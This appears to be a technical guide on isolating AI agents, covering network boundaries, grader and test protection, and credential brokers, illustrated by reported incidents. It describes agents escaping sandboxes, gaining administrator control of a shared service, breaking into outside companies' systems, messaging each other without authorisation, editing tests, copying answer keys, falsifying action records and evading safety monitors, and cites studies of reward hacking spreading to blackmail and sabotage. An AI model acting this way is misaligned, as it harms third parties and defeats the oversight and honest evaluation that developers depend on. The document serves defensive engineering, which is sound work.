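
| Network access | Useful work it allows | Main remaining risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tasks whose files and tools are all in the sandbox | Weaknesses in the sandbox itself | Staff must supply everything in advance |
| Internal package service | Installing software libraries | The service may connect agents to each other or to the outside | Someone must isolate and maintain the service |
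| Stored copy of web pages | Searching and reading | The copy may contain answers to test tasks | Pages go out of date and sites do not respond to actions |
| Live internet through a gateway | Using current information and real services | Harm to other people's systems | Staff must filter and log traffic continually |

Cutting off an agent's access to the live internet protects outsiders. It also protects test results, because the agent can't look up published answers. But it causes problems when tasks assume a connection. In a May 2026 training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to online documents it couldn't access. After working on the task at length, the agent tried to get around the restriction. Before closing a connection, a developer should check which tasks depend on it and either supply the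 missing files or withdraw those tasks.

An agent can practise searching and reading on a stored copy of the web, but it can't do things like place an order. Simulated websites fill part of this gap. Huxiu gives the example of WebArena, an independent research project that packages a shop, a forum and other sites so that researchers can run them on their own machines. The sites have working functions and realistic data, so a test can check whether the agent actually created a new code repository, for example. But someone has to build and maintain each site, and an agent that does well on a simulated shop may still fail on a real one whose pages change every week.

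### Who may change the boundary

An isolation boundary does not reliably contain an agent that can change it. OpenAI's redesign includes technical controls to prevent workloads and compromised supporting services from changing their own network limits or creating new outbound paths. The payroll agent's network rules must therefore be stored where neither the agent's account nor the sandbox's administrator account can write to them.

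If the researcher who designs a task can also open the network for it, an agent using the researcher's credential can do the same. Under separation of duty, the researcher would request the change and someone responsible for the infrastructure would approve it, preferably with an expiry date. In a company where thousands of researchers build and modify environments, the wait for approval could be long, and people tired of waiting will ask for permanent exceptions. OpenAI now decides case by case whether its lower-risk research workloads can fetch live web pages.

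Approving each change separately can still leave security gaps. OpenAI notes that these gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, any one of which might look harmless to the person approving it. The boundary therefore has to be checked with all the changes in place. Before a run starts, an automatic test can try to reach a destination that should be closed from inside the sandbox, and block the run if the connection succeeds. The safety case can then cite the test result from the day of the run as well as the approved settings.

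### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident began in an environment that had several of these controls. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, the company ran the evaluation without the safeguards it applies to its public products.

Each run had its own container, and OpenAI set the network limits separately from the container. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet or tools, while others had limited browsing or could install software packages. Containers got packages from an internal service instead of public sites. OpenAI expected this to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable. In a July update to its first disclosure (2026), OpenAI said the ExploitGym environment gave the models no direct internet access.

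The statement was accurate, but the package service itself had internet access so that it could fetch packages. It also served many workloads, many of which shared a credential by design. Runs that were supposed to be separate from one another and from the outside world therefore all depended on one service remaining secure. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to tell which run made which request.

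One warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed agents communicating when they should not have been and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and the package service, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

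Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents made the package service unavailable, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, it removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. However, OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

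The company rebuilt the package service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Over the following week, agents got out of OpenAI's environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without naming OpenAI as the source. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI did not investigate its agents again until 19 July, when it received an alert about unusual activity. It connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert and 13 days after the evaluations resumed.

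The repairs in early July dealt with the weakness that OpenAI had found, but sandboxes with no direct internet access could still reach a shared service that was connected to the internet. This arrangement had made the weakness so serious. A reviewer deciding whether to let the evaluations resume could have asked what would happen if the service had another unknown flaw, and the answer would have been much the same as before the repairs.

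After 20 July, OpenAI went further and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, including its database and storage. It required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a lightweight virtual machine, at first with no outbound connections. It restricted the connection to its web cache, blocked access to the package service and then removed that service from the environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the activity, and of any models derived from it.

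OpenAI paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting for their new environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work because stricter isolation had delayed some of that too. Part of the delay was due to Astra's cybersecurity abilities rather than the incident.

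### Advanced capabilities or ordinary bad segregation

OpenAI says this happened partly because its models had become too capable for its controls. The company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found several previously unknown flaws and combined them. They also shared discoveries between runs, so one agent could continue where another had stopped. OpenAI concluded that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

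The company also blames the models' behaviour. The agents were looking for answers to the evaluation tasks, a form of reward hacking, and they persisted on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had described similar persistence in its earlier account of a model built for long-running work. Previous models usually stopped and returned to the user at the limits of a sandbox, but the new model often kept trying. A sandbox might therefore have held for years because earlier models hadn't tried very hard to get out.

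A security engineer could explain much of the same record as ordinary poor segregation. Many untrusted programs shared a credential and a service, and the service had a connection that the programs were not supposed to have. Staff saw an alert but let the run continue, and later restarted the work with the shared service still in place. None of this depends on an AI having written the programs, and Anderson's panel had already planned for malicious users in 1972.

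OpenAI concedes part of this argument. It says that groups of agents do not change the rules of computer intrusion, and that it is as important as ever to give each program only the access it needs, separate systems and authenticate users properly. It also acknowledges that early signals should have triggered a faster response.

The segregation argument seems to explain the size of the incident better than the capability argument does. Designers of secure systems normally assume that their software has unknown flaws, and a design in which flaws in one service can connect many isolated runs to the internet is weak against any capable attacker. But agents that can find and combine several new flaws might also have got through separate services, though this would have taken more work and given the monitors more chances to notice. The capability argument matters most for the next model, because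 a sandbox's record with weaker or less persistent models is poor evidence that it will hold.

### What the production harness changed

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI normally evaluates research models with short, generic prompts instead.

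The size of the effect suggests that customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another. Part of the effect presumably comes from instructions, which are not an enforcement layer.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Suppose that an agent with a plain prompt attacks infrastructure in 20 percent of runs, and that the production setup reduces this a hundredfold, to 0.2 percent. If the company runs each task once, the expected number of attacks falls from about 180 to about 2. The chance of at least one attack is still 83 percent, and one may be enough to compromise the infrastructure if only the prompt protects it.

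If the company also has isolation that stops 99 percent of attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1.8 percent. With the same isolation and the plain prompt, it would be 83 percent again, so in this example neither measure is enough alone, but they work well together. The starting rate and the 99 percent are invented, and the calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. Agents that can tell each other what worked would succeed more often than calculated here.

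Developers run some evaluations without production safeguards, so the most dangerous tests may have the fewest restraints on the model's behaviour and therefore depend most heavily on the sandbox.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

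In these cases the models did not have to break through a boundary. Anthropic's prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the evaluation environment. Neither company knew that the machines had internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July, the day after it began its review.

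A safety case for those evaluations would have assumed that "the model has no internet access", and people at both companies would have agreed. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, as would monitoring the logs in real time. The check seems the better option because it takes little effort and would happen before the model did anything. A developer should also hold an outside supplier's environment to the same standard as its own. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which avoids the risk that each company assumes the other has secured the environment.

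The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse. The models' task was to break into fictional companies, and they had a reason to treat any system they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. It contrasts them with OpenAI's, in which models exploited a new flaw to escape.

That description fits how the models reached the internet better than it fits everything they did there. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, recognised that the target was real and continued. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, considered that its target might be real but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, a research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped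 earlier. As Anthropic says, three cases in different conditions are too few to establish a trend.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how often a model will misuse an open connection, because the total includes both runs in which the boundary held and runs in which it may have been open. To estimate how often misuse occurs when the connection is open, a reviewer would need to know how many of the runs had the misconfiguration.

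The evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure that had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic, but not the three outside organisations. Two of them noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its sandbox works.

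### OpenAI's offline training environment

On 20 September, about two months after OpenAI began its rebuild, another of its models found a way to the internet during training, this time because of a misconfiguration. The case falls somewhere between the company's July incident and Anthropic's. According to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened its containment and resumed on 1 October.

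On 23 October, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. Models instead search and browse an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages, where they can't affect anyone else's website. They still have browsers, coding tools and programs for operating a computer, all inside the closed environment. Each task's authorisation determines which files, tools and services an agent can use, and agents can communicate only if the task allows it. According to InternetUA (2026), Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier.

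The outer layers are designed on the assumption that the inner ones can fail. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's firewalls and identity controls should prevent a model from connecting freely to the internet or moving to other internal systems, even if it has taken over the physical server. This assumption is much more demanding than the one behind the old package service. OpenAI has also made intensive red-teaming part of the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed, and says it has fixed problems the testing revealed.

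The environment is still not completely disconnected. According to Huxiu, OpenAI says the infrastructure needs some outside connections to collect performance measurements, record logs and manage identities. These services now need the scrutiny that the package service should have had, and each belongs on the map of what the model can reach indirectly.

OpenAI says it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", as quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. This wording does not rule out narrow connections that someone has authorised. The requirement is a goal, so the safety case has to supply evidence that the environment meets it. According to the same article, an OpenAI security engineer had told critics in September that sandboxing was harder than it sounded but still tractable. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI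 models on the open internet* adds that the engineer considered it hard because training runs need many kinds of resources and tools.

How much useful learning the models lose offline remains unknown. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", as quoted by Engadget, which implies that some evaluations still need it. Many of its models will later power agents such as Dots, which browse real websites and use apps for customers, so models trained on stored pages will eventually have to handle live ones that involve logins, payments and other people's data. Before release, the developer will need some evidence of how a model behaves on live sites. Any test that provides this evidence will need its own boundary, which limits the model to a short list of sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

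## Protecting test suites, answer keys and graders

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach outside its task, but developers often put tests inside the sandbox because the agent needs them to find out whether its code works. These tests form a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. The company that assigned the work also needs tests, to decide whether to believe the agent. If both use the same tests, the agent can see what it has to pass and may be able to change it.

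### Cheating when the tests contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit this access. It uses coding tasks from two established benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written specification. One version changes a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 4 has to return 5. Another keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input. Agents are told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they find a faulty test. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

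The larger tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the 349 SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of 103 shorter programming problems with one changed answer. The eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how often current models cheat.

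Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent on the short problems with contradictory tests, but a similar change reduced it only from 66 percent to 54 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. A developer who tried the stricter wording only on the short problems would have badly overestimated its effect on the SWE-bench tasks.

### Four levels of access to the tests

A developer can restrict access to the tests instead of relying on instructions. Each restriction prevents some kinds of cheating but usually leaves the agent with less feedback.

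| Arrangement | What it prevents | What the agent can still do | Feedback the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can edit | Nothing | Change the tests, or write code that fits them | None |
| Read-only tests | Passing by changing a test | Write code that fits the tests but not the specification | None |
| Hidden tests | Writing code to fit tests it has read | Find the answers elsewhere, or interfere with a grader on the same machine | Details of what failed |
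| Grading on a separate machine | Changing the grader or score from the agent's sandbox | Submit a leaked answer, or code that misbehaves when the grader runs it | All results, unless the grader returns some |

Making the tests read-only takes little work, but how much it helps depends on the model. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79 percent of their successful cheating. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, so they had more ways left to cheat when they could no longer edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues enforced the restriction by restoring the original tests before scoring, which works as long as the originals are stored where the agent cannot change them.

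An agent may also anticipate that the grader will restore the original tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes an agent that was deciding whether to undo its changes to the tests. It considered whether the grader would replace the tests anyway. Replacing them would have protected the score, but the agent was by then reasoning about the grader as well as the software.

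Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, honest tasks. Part of the drop in cheating follows from the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly match an arbitrary wrong answer it has never seen. Hidden tests removed the means of cheating but did not necessarily make the agents more willing to follow the specification.

Feedback can gradually reveal hidden tests. Ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. If the grader reports separately on each of 20 hidden tests, ten submissions give the agent 200 results. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents could see the tests. Letting them submit several times with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent. The payroll company's split between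 practice tests and hidden tests keeps most of the benefit of feedback, as long as the agent never receives results from the hidden tests.

### Keeping the grader on its own machine

Hidden tests offer less protection if the grader runs where the agent works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported such a case in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025). In 6 of 24 runs of a task to speed up a program, the agent interfered with the grader or copied the grader's answer.

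For many coding tasks, the grader needs very little from the agent's machine. In SWE-bench, as Epoch AI describes it, the model receives the code from before the repair and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, which is a file listing its changes. The grader applies the patch to a copy of the code and runs two groups of tests, one that should pass only after the bug is fixed and one that should pass both before and after. Nothing else on the agent's machine, including altered tools and programs still running, has to be copied to the grader.

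The submitted code still has to run somewhere, and it could interfere with whatever runs beside it. For the payroll agent, the company could run the repaired program in one sandbox, where it calculates payments from test inputs, and compare those payments with the expected ones on another machine. The agent's code would then never run on the machine that holds the answer key. If speed counts towards the score, the company should also time the program from outside the sandbox.

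The grader also has to treat everything it receives as possibly hostile. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says that models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, including by attacking the grader's environment. Models tried to falsify the record of their actions, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

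Separate grading can cause honest work to fail. If the payroll agent installs a library in its sandbox and the grading machine doesn't have it, a correct repair that uses the library won't run. The company should keep the software on the two machines identical and report installation errors separately from wrong payments. Otherwise it may conclude that the agent cannot do the task, and in training it would penalise a good solution.

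### How answers leak through history and public pages

Hiding the tests from an agent is not enough if the agent can find the answer. Benchmark builders like to use real bugs that someone has already fixed, because the fix can serve as the answer key. They set the code back to its state before the fix, but the code's repository, which stores each saved change as a commit, may still contain the later commits, including the fix.

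*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the version history before editing anything, found the original fix and copied it almost line by line. The grader would be correct to accept the resulting code, but the score would be weak evidence that the agent could have repaired the bug without seeing that fix.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured how much such leaks can raise scores. It found that later commits were still available in a multilingual version of SWE-bench because an earlier cleaning step had covered only Python projects. It tested eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing these commits, and none scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Some of the smaller drops could be chance, but a ranking made before the cleaning would have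 favoured the models that used the leak most.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that a model can benefit from leaked history without having memorised the answer during training, because the environment supplies it during the test. This makes the leak easier to fix than memorisation, since the developer can clean the environment without retraining the model.

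One thorough remedy is to delete the history and start a new repository with a single commit. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, does this and also gives the files uniform dates. The original dates could have shown which files the benchmark's builders had altered. However, engineers use a project's history to understand its code, so a test without history measures a somewhat different skill.

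*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) kept the commit history from before the fix and removed only the fix and everything after it. An automatic check before each run cancelled the run if any of the removed commits were still there. A subsequent audit of 386 saved runs found five in which the agent had consulted older commits affecting the same files as the fix. Those commits were a legitimate part of the project's history, and removing them would have changed the task, so the researchers chose to detect and exclude such runs instead.

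Cleaning the repository doesn't remove copies of the fix from the public internet. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, audited runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on public benchmarks. Cursor reports that in 57 percent of the runs the model found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost exactly, and in 9 percent it searched the repository's history for the fix. These are the vendor's own figures, and the model might have solved some of the tasks without looking. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI developer Poolside, reports that after Poolside cleaned the local history, its agent looked for the project's public repository instead.

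Installed software can also reveal that a bug has already been fixed. In one of Cursor's examples, the test machine had a version of the program from after the fix. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with that version and could have inferred from the result that a fix existed. Test builders therefore have to check the whole machine, not just the folder with the code.

According to OpenAI, the vast majority of cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in version history. It also says the line between cheating and legitimate work is hard to draw, because a shortcut can be what the user wants. An engineer who looks up a known fix is doing their job well. The developer therefore has to decide whether a test measures the ability to find a solution or to work one out, tell the agent which sources it may use, and block the others.

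### The reference answer that an agent could copy

A private answer can also leak if the agent can reach where the developer keeps it. OpenAI found such a case when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs.

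A flaw in the setup let the agent access the original and copy it into its submission. The grader compared the submission with the reference, found a match and gave a reward. The grader worked as its designers intended, but the task no longer measured what they wanted.

The comparison tool was reasonable to provide, since the agent needed some way to learn how the library behaved. But it also linked the agent's environment to the store that held the answer, and that store accepted files from the agent. A safer design would keep the reference on a machine that accepts only test inputs in a fixed format and returns only outputs. The grader could also compare the text of the submission with the reference. An agent that recreated a large library from its behaviour alone would be extremely unlikely to produce identical code, so an exact match should trigger a review instead of a reward.

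### Tasks that have no honest solution

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where models have to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computers. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through any action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition does not assume that the model intended to deceive anyone. AISI used an automated monitor to read the record of each run, and refined the monitor against examples that people had identified.

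All five models attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 percent (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 percent |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The rates measure attempts, not successes. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. AISI warns that pressure to test models quickly could make this checking hard, because it takes time. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, which it attributes largely to differences in training.

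The most serious attempt AISI describes came during a task that was impossible to solve because it was misconfigured. The model went outside AISI's systems to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

OpenAI's records also support this. ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up in the messages as a task that at least one model had solved.

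The benchmark's creators say only that some of these tasks may be impossible, and others may just be very hard. Agents also tend to work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to take part in the messaging. The figures can't separate the effect of an unsolvable task from that of extra time. The developer's remedy is much the same in either case, which is to give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

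In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic reports a fourth, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had earlier considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures, but it now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

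Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a security task with no permitted solution. In a simulation of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

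### Letting the agent report a bad task

Zhong and colleagues let agents that found an error in their task submit a fixed phrase asking for human help, which ended the run immediately. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Performance on tasks with correct tests fell only slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so developers should check that it works for the model they are using.

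In training, the developer must also decide how to score such a report. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a failure earns nothing and reporting an impossible task earns 0.2. If an agent has no honest way to pass but can cheat successfully 30 percent of the time, cheating earns 0.3 points on average, so training favours it over reporting. If better isolation lowers that success rate to 5 percent, cheating earns 0.05 on average and training favours reporting.

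Raising the reward for a report would also discourage cheating but encourage agents to give up. With a reward of 0.2, an agent does better by reporting any task it has less than a 20 percent chance of solving, even if the task is sound. The developer can avoid this by giving the points only when a person confirms that the task was faulty. This takes staff time but also produces a list of tasks to repair.

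### Why a leaky grader does more harm in training

Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 5 percent of attempts and finds a cheat that always passes in 1 percent. In a test, the cheating raises the measured pass rate from 5 percent to about 6 percent, which makes the score slightly wrong but doesn't change the model.

Training uses the score to change the model. Cheating accounts for 1 percent of the attempts but about 17 percent of the passes. If each round of training made the agent cheat in the same share of attempts as it had in its previous passes, cheating would make up 17 percent of attempts after one round, 80 percent after two and 99 percent after three. Real training takes smaller steps, and the agent may get better at solving the task honestly, but training still pushes it towards cheating as long as cheating passes more often than honest work.

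OpenAI saw cheating increase over the training runs that led to the models in the Hugging Face incident. Copying the library was one of the attempts that earned a reward. OpenAI says it has closed the vast majority of the loopholes it has found but still misses some as tasks become more complex and models more capable.

The behaviour can also spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and prompts that hinted at ways to cheat. They also trained it on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated tasks, including one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it.

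Models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training, and their misaligned behaviour increased as they learned. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase. This is good evidence that the loopholes caused the increase, although the experiment used one fairly small model, gave it hints that a developer would not normally give, and relied on other AI models as judges. The result replicates an earlier finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). According to Jose and Stastny, they reported that models trained on exploitable coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

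Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable for this task, largely prevented the spread. The model still cheated, so the technique doesn't make the score valid. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as harmless. The model's statements about cheating were then favourable, as intended, but after the later training it was more misaligned than the model trained without the documents.

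*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model escaped its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

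However, Qi and colleagues' model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or reward for misbehaving. Jose and Stastny found a broader change, and the difference may come from the models, the training or the tests. Qi and colleagues' result is more troubling for a safety case, because ordinary alignment tests would probably have missed the problem. They deliberately chose environments with known loopholes, so their model shows what could happen without precautions, not how current products behave. They conclude only that cheating in training is a plausible contributor to the recent security incidents.

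A developer who finds a leak in a training grader has to deal with the model as well as the grader, because repairing the grader prevents further reinforcement but does not undo what the model has already learned. The developer may have to return to a version of the model from before the leak, and should at least test the model on tasks where the grader is visible and cheating is possible.

### Testing the grader itself

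A grader can fail by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. Developers tend to worry more about accepting bad work, but a grader that rejects correct solutions makes a sound task impossible, much like the altered tasks in *ImpossibleBench*.

Such faults are common even in well-known benchmarks. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The auditors found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of these tasks. They had picked tasks that a leading model did not consistently solve, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Bhati also cites SWE-Marathon, a set of very long coding tasks, where researchers observed reward hacking in 13.8 percent of runs. He concludes that engineers should treat the checking program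 as a product in its own right.

The simplest way to check a grader is to give it submissions whose quality is already known. For an ordinary task, the original human fix should pass and a submission that changes nothing should fail. Zhong and colleagues tried both on their altered SWE-bench tasks, where both should have failed. They discarded 8.8 percent of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4 percent of those with contradictory tests because one of the two submissions passed.

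The company should also test the payroll grader on submissions that cheat on purpose. If the grader rejects all of 300 independent examples of one kind of cheating, the company can be 95 percent confident that it accepts less than 1 percent of such submissions. The result doesn't cover kinds of cheating that nobody thought to include, so the company should add an example whenever it catches an agent using a new method. If the grader is an AI model, the examples should include work from the model it will grade, since the two may share blind spots.

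### A checklist for the developer and reviewer

Before relying on a score, the developer should be able to show a reviewer a record for each of these points:

- The score comes from a machine that the agent cannot write to and that receives only the submitted work.
- The submitted code never runs in the same sandbox as the expected answers.
- The tests behind the final score have never returned results to this model or been used to train it.
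- An automatic check found no later commits, hidden tests or reference answers in the agent's environment before the run started.
- The grader accepted known good submissions and rejected empty and deliberately dishonest ones, and the developer repeated this check after the last change to the grader.
- Someone who did not write the grader has read a sample of the passes and failures.
- The agent can end a run by reporting a faulty task, and a person reads the report.
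- The test set includes some tasks that the developer knows to be impossible, and the results state how often the agent reported those and how often it wrongly reported sound ones.
- For every leak found in a training grader, the developer has listed the model versions trained with it and what it did about each of them.

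## Keeping credentials, signing keys and release decisions away from the model

An agent has to log in to other systems while it works, and afterwards someone has to decide whether its work goes live. Both steps depend on secrets. An agent with a copy of a password can do anything the password allows. An agent that can obtain the release-signing key can approve its own repair, no matter how well the company has protected the grader.

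### How a credential broker works

Developers usually give an agent its credentials in a file or setting that the agent's program can read. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out that the agent can then reveal a credential as well as use it. A prompt injection, text in a web page or file that the model mistakes for an instruction, might make it reveal one. They propose giving the agent permission to perform a narrow action instead of the credential itself.

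The service that makes this possible is a broker, which holds the credentials and makes calls for the agent. Suppose the payroll agent needs the latest code from a private repository:

1. The agent asks the broker to fetch the code. The request contains no password for the repository.
2. The broker identifies the run that sent the request and checks whether its policy lets that run read this repository.
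3. If so, the broker adds the credential and sends the request on. If not, it refuses, and nothing reaches the repository.
4. The broker removes any secrets from the reply and passes the code to the agent.
5. The broker records the request and the decision.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare agents. An audit had found credentials scattered across start-up scripts, project folders and settings files that any user could read. The new design puts them all in a sidecar, a second container that runs next to the agent's. The sidecar also limits the rate, size and destination of the agent's requests. The credentials are only as safe as the boundary between the two containers.

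An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests to the broker, but only those the policy allows will succeed. A policy that lets the agent change anything in the repository therefore protects the password but not the code. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system that restricts changes further. An agent running in an automated workflow can read the repository but can only queue changes to it. After the agent exits, other programs check that each change has a permitted type, enforce a limit such as three proposed code changes per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links.

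GitHub acknowledges that keeping every secret from an agent makes the agent less useful, because coding work needs compilers, scripts and much else on the machine. As a compromise, it lets the agent read the host machine's files but not change them, and hides selected folders. The agent could still read a secret in a folder that nobody thought to hide.

The broker is now part of the trusted base. If all runs share one broker with wide permissions, a flaw in it could expose every run.

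### Limiting what each credential allows

A broker is safer if the credentials it uses are limited. In Docker's sandboxes for agents, the user stores a secret in one step and specifies which internet domains may receive it in another, so storing a secret doesn't authorise an agent to use it everywhere.

Anthropic applies a similar limit to code changes in the hosted version of its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox contains a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the credential and confirms that the agent is writing to the branch (a separate line of changes) the user chose. If both checks pass, the proxy then attaches the real access token and contacts GitHub. Someone who steals the credential from the sandbox still has to get past these checks.

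If a credential expires quickly, a thief has less time to use it. A 90-day key gives a thief about 13,000 times as long as a ten-minute key. But an agent can do a lot in ten minutes, so short-lived credentials still need narrow permissions.

Each run should also have its own credential. The company can then tell from the log which run made each request, and can revoke one run's access without interrupting the others. OpenAI could do neither with the credential its workloads shared in July 2026.

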